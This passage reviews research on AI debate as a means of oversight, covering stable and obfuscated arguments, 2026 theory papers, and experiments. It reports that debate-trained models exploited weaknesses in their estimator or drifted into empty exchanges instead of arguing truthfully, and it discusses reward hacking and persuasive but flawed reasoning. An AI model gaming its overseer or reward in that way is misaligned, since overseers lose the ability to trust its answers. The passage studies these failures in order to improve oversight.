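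Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent pieces of evidence, because a majority vote then corrects the errors. They leave open whether weaker conditions would be enough and how often people can find independent evidence in practice. Several radiologists who sense that a mammogram is abnormal may have learned from similar pictures, and copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. A judge would need to know about these connections before counting their opinions as independent evidence.

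Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscated arguments are. She thought it was easy to name examples of knowledge that no compact, stable argument supports, such as a model's ability to translate a language it learned without paired translations. But she allowed that such cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims that depend on every step and prover-estimator debate for conclusions from noisy evidence. Neither method could suit expert intuitions if they rely on precise combinations of facts that nobody can state exactly enough for Lean.

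Later theory has relaxed some of the requirements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case, whereas those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold on average. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single untrusted system can prove its answer to a weaker checker, without an opponent, if the computation is robust to errors. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this research should centre on learning, which would bring the theory closer to skills that come from experience.

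Experiments have given mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a model with one billion weights, one as prover and one as estimator, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, rather than learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou argue that the small size of the models doesn't fully explain this, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may still be hard to learn from. But before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

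*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had more success with a more conventional debate, in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's work in mathematics. Debate kept the judge's performance stable, but the stronger model's accuracy levelled off below what training on known correct answers could achieve. The paper warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when a question has no objective answer. It also measured success by whether the final answer was correct, so a model could have done well with flawed reasoning.
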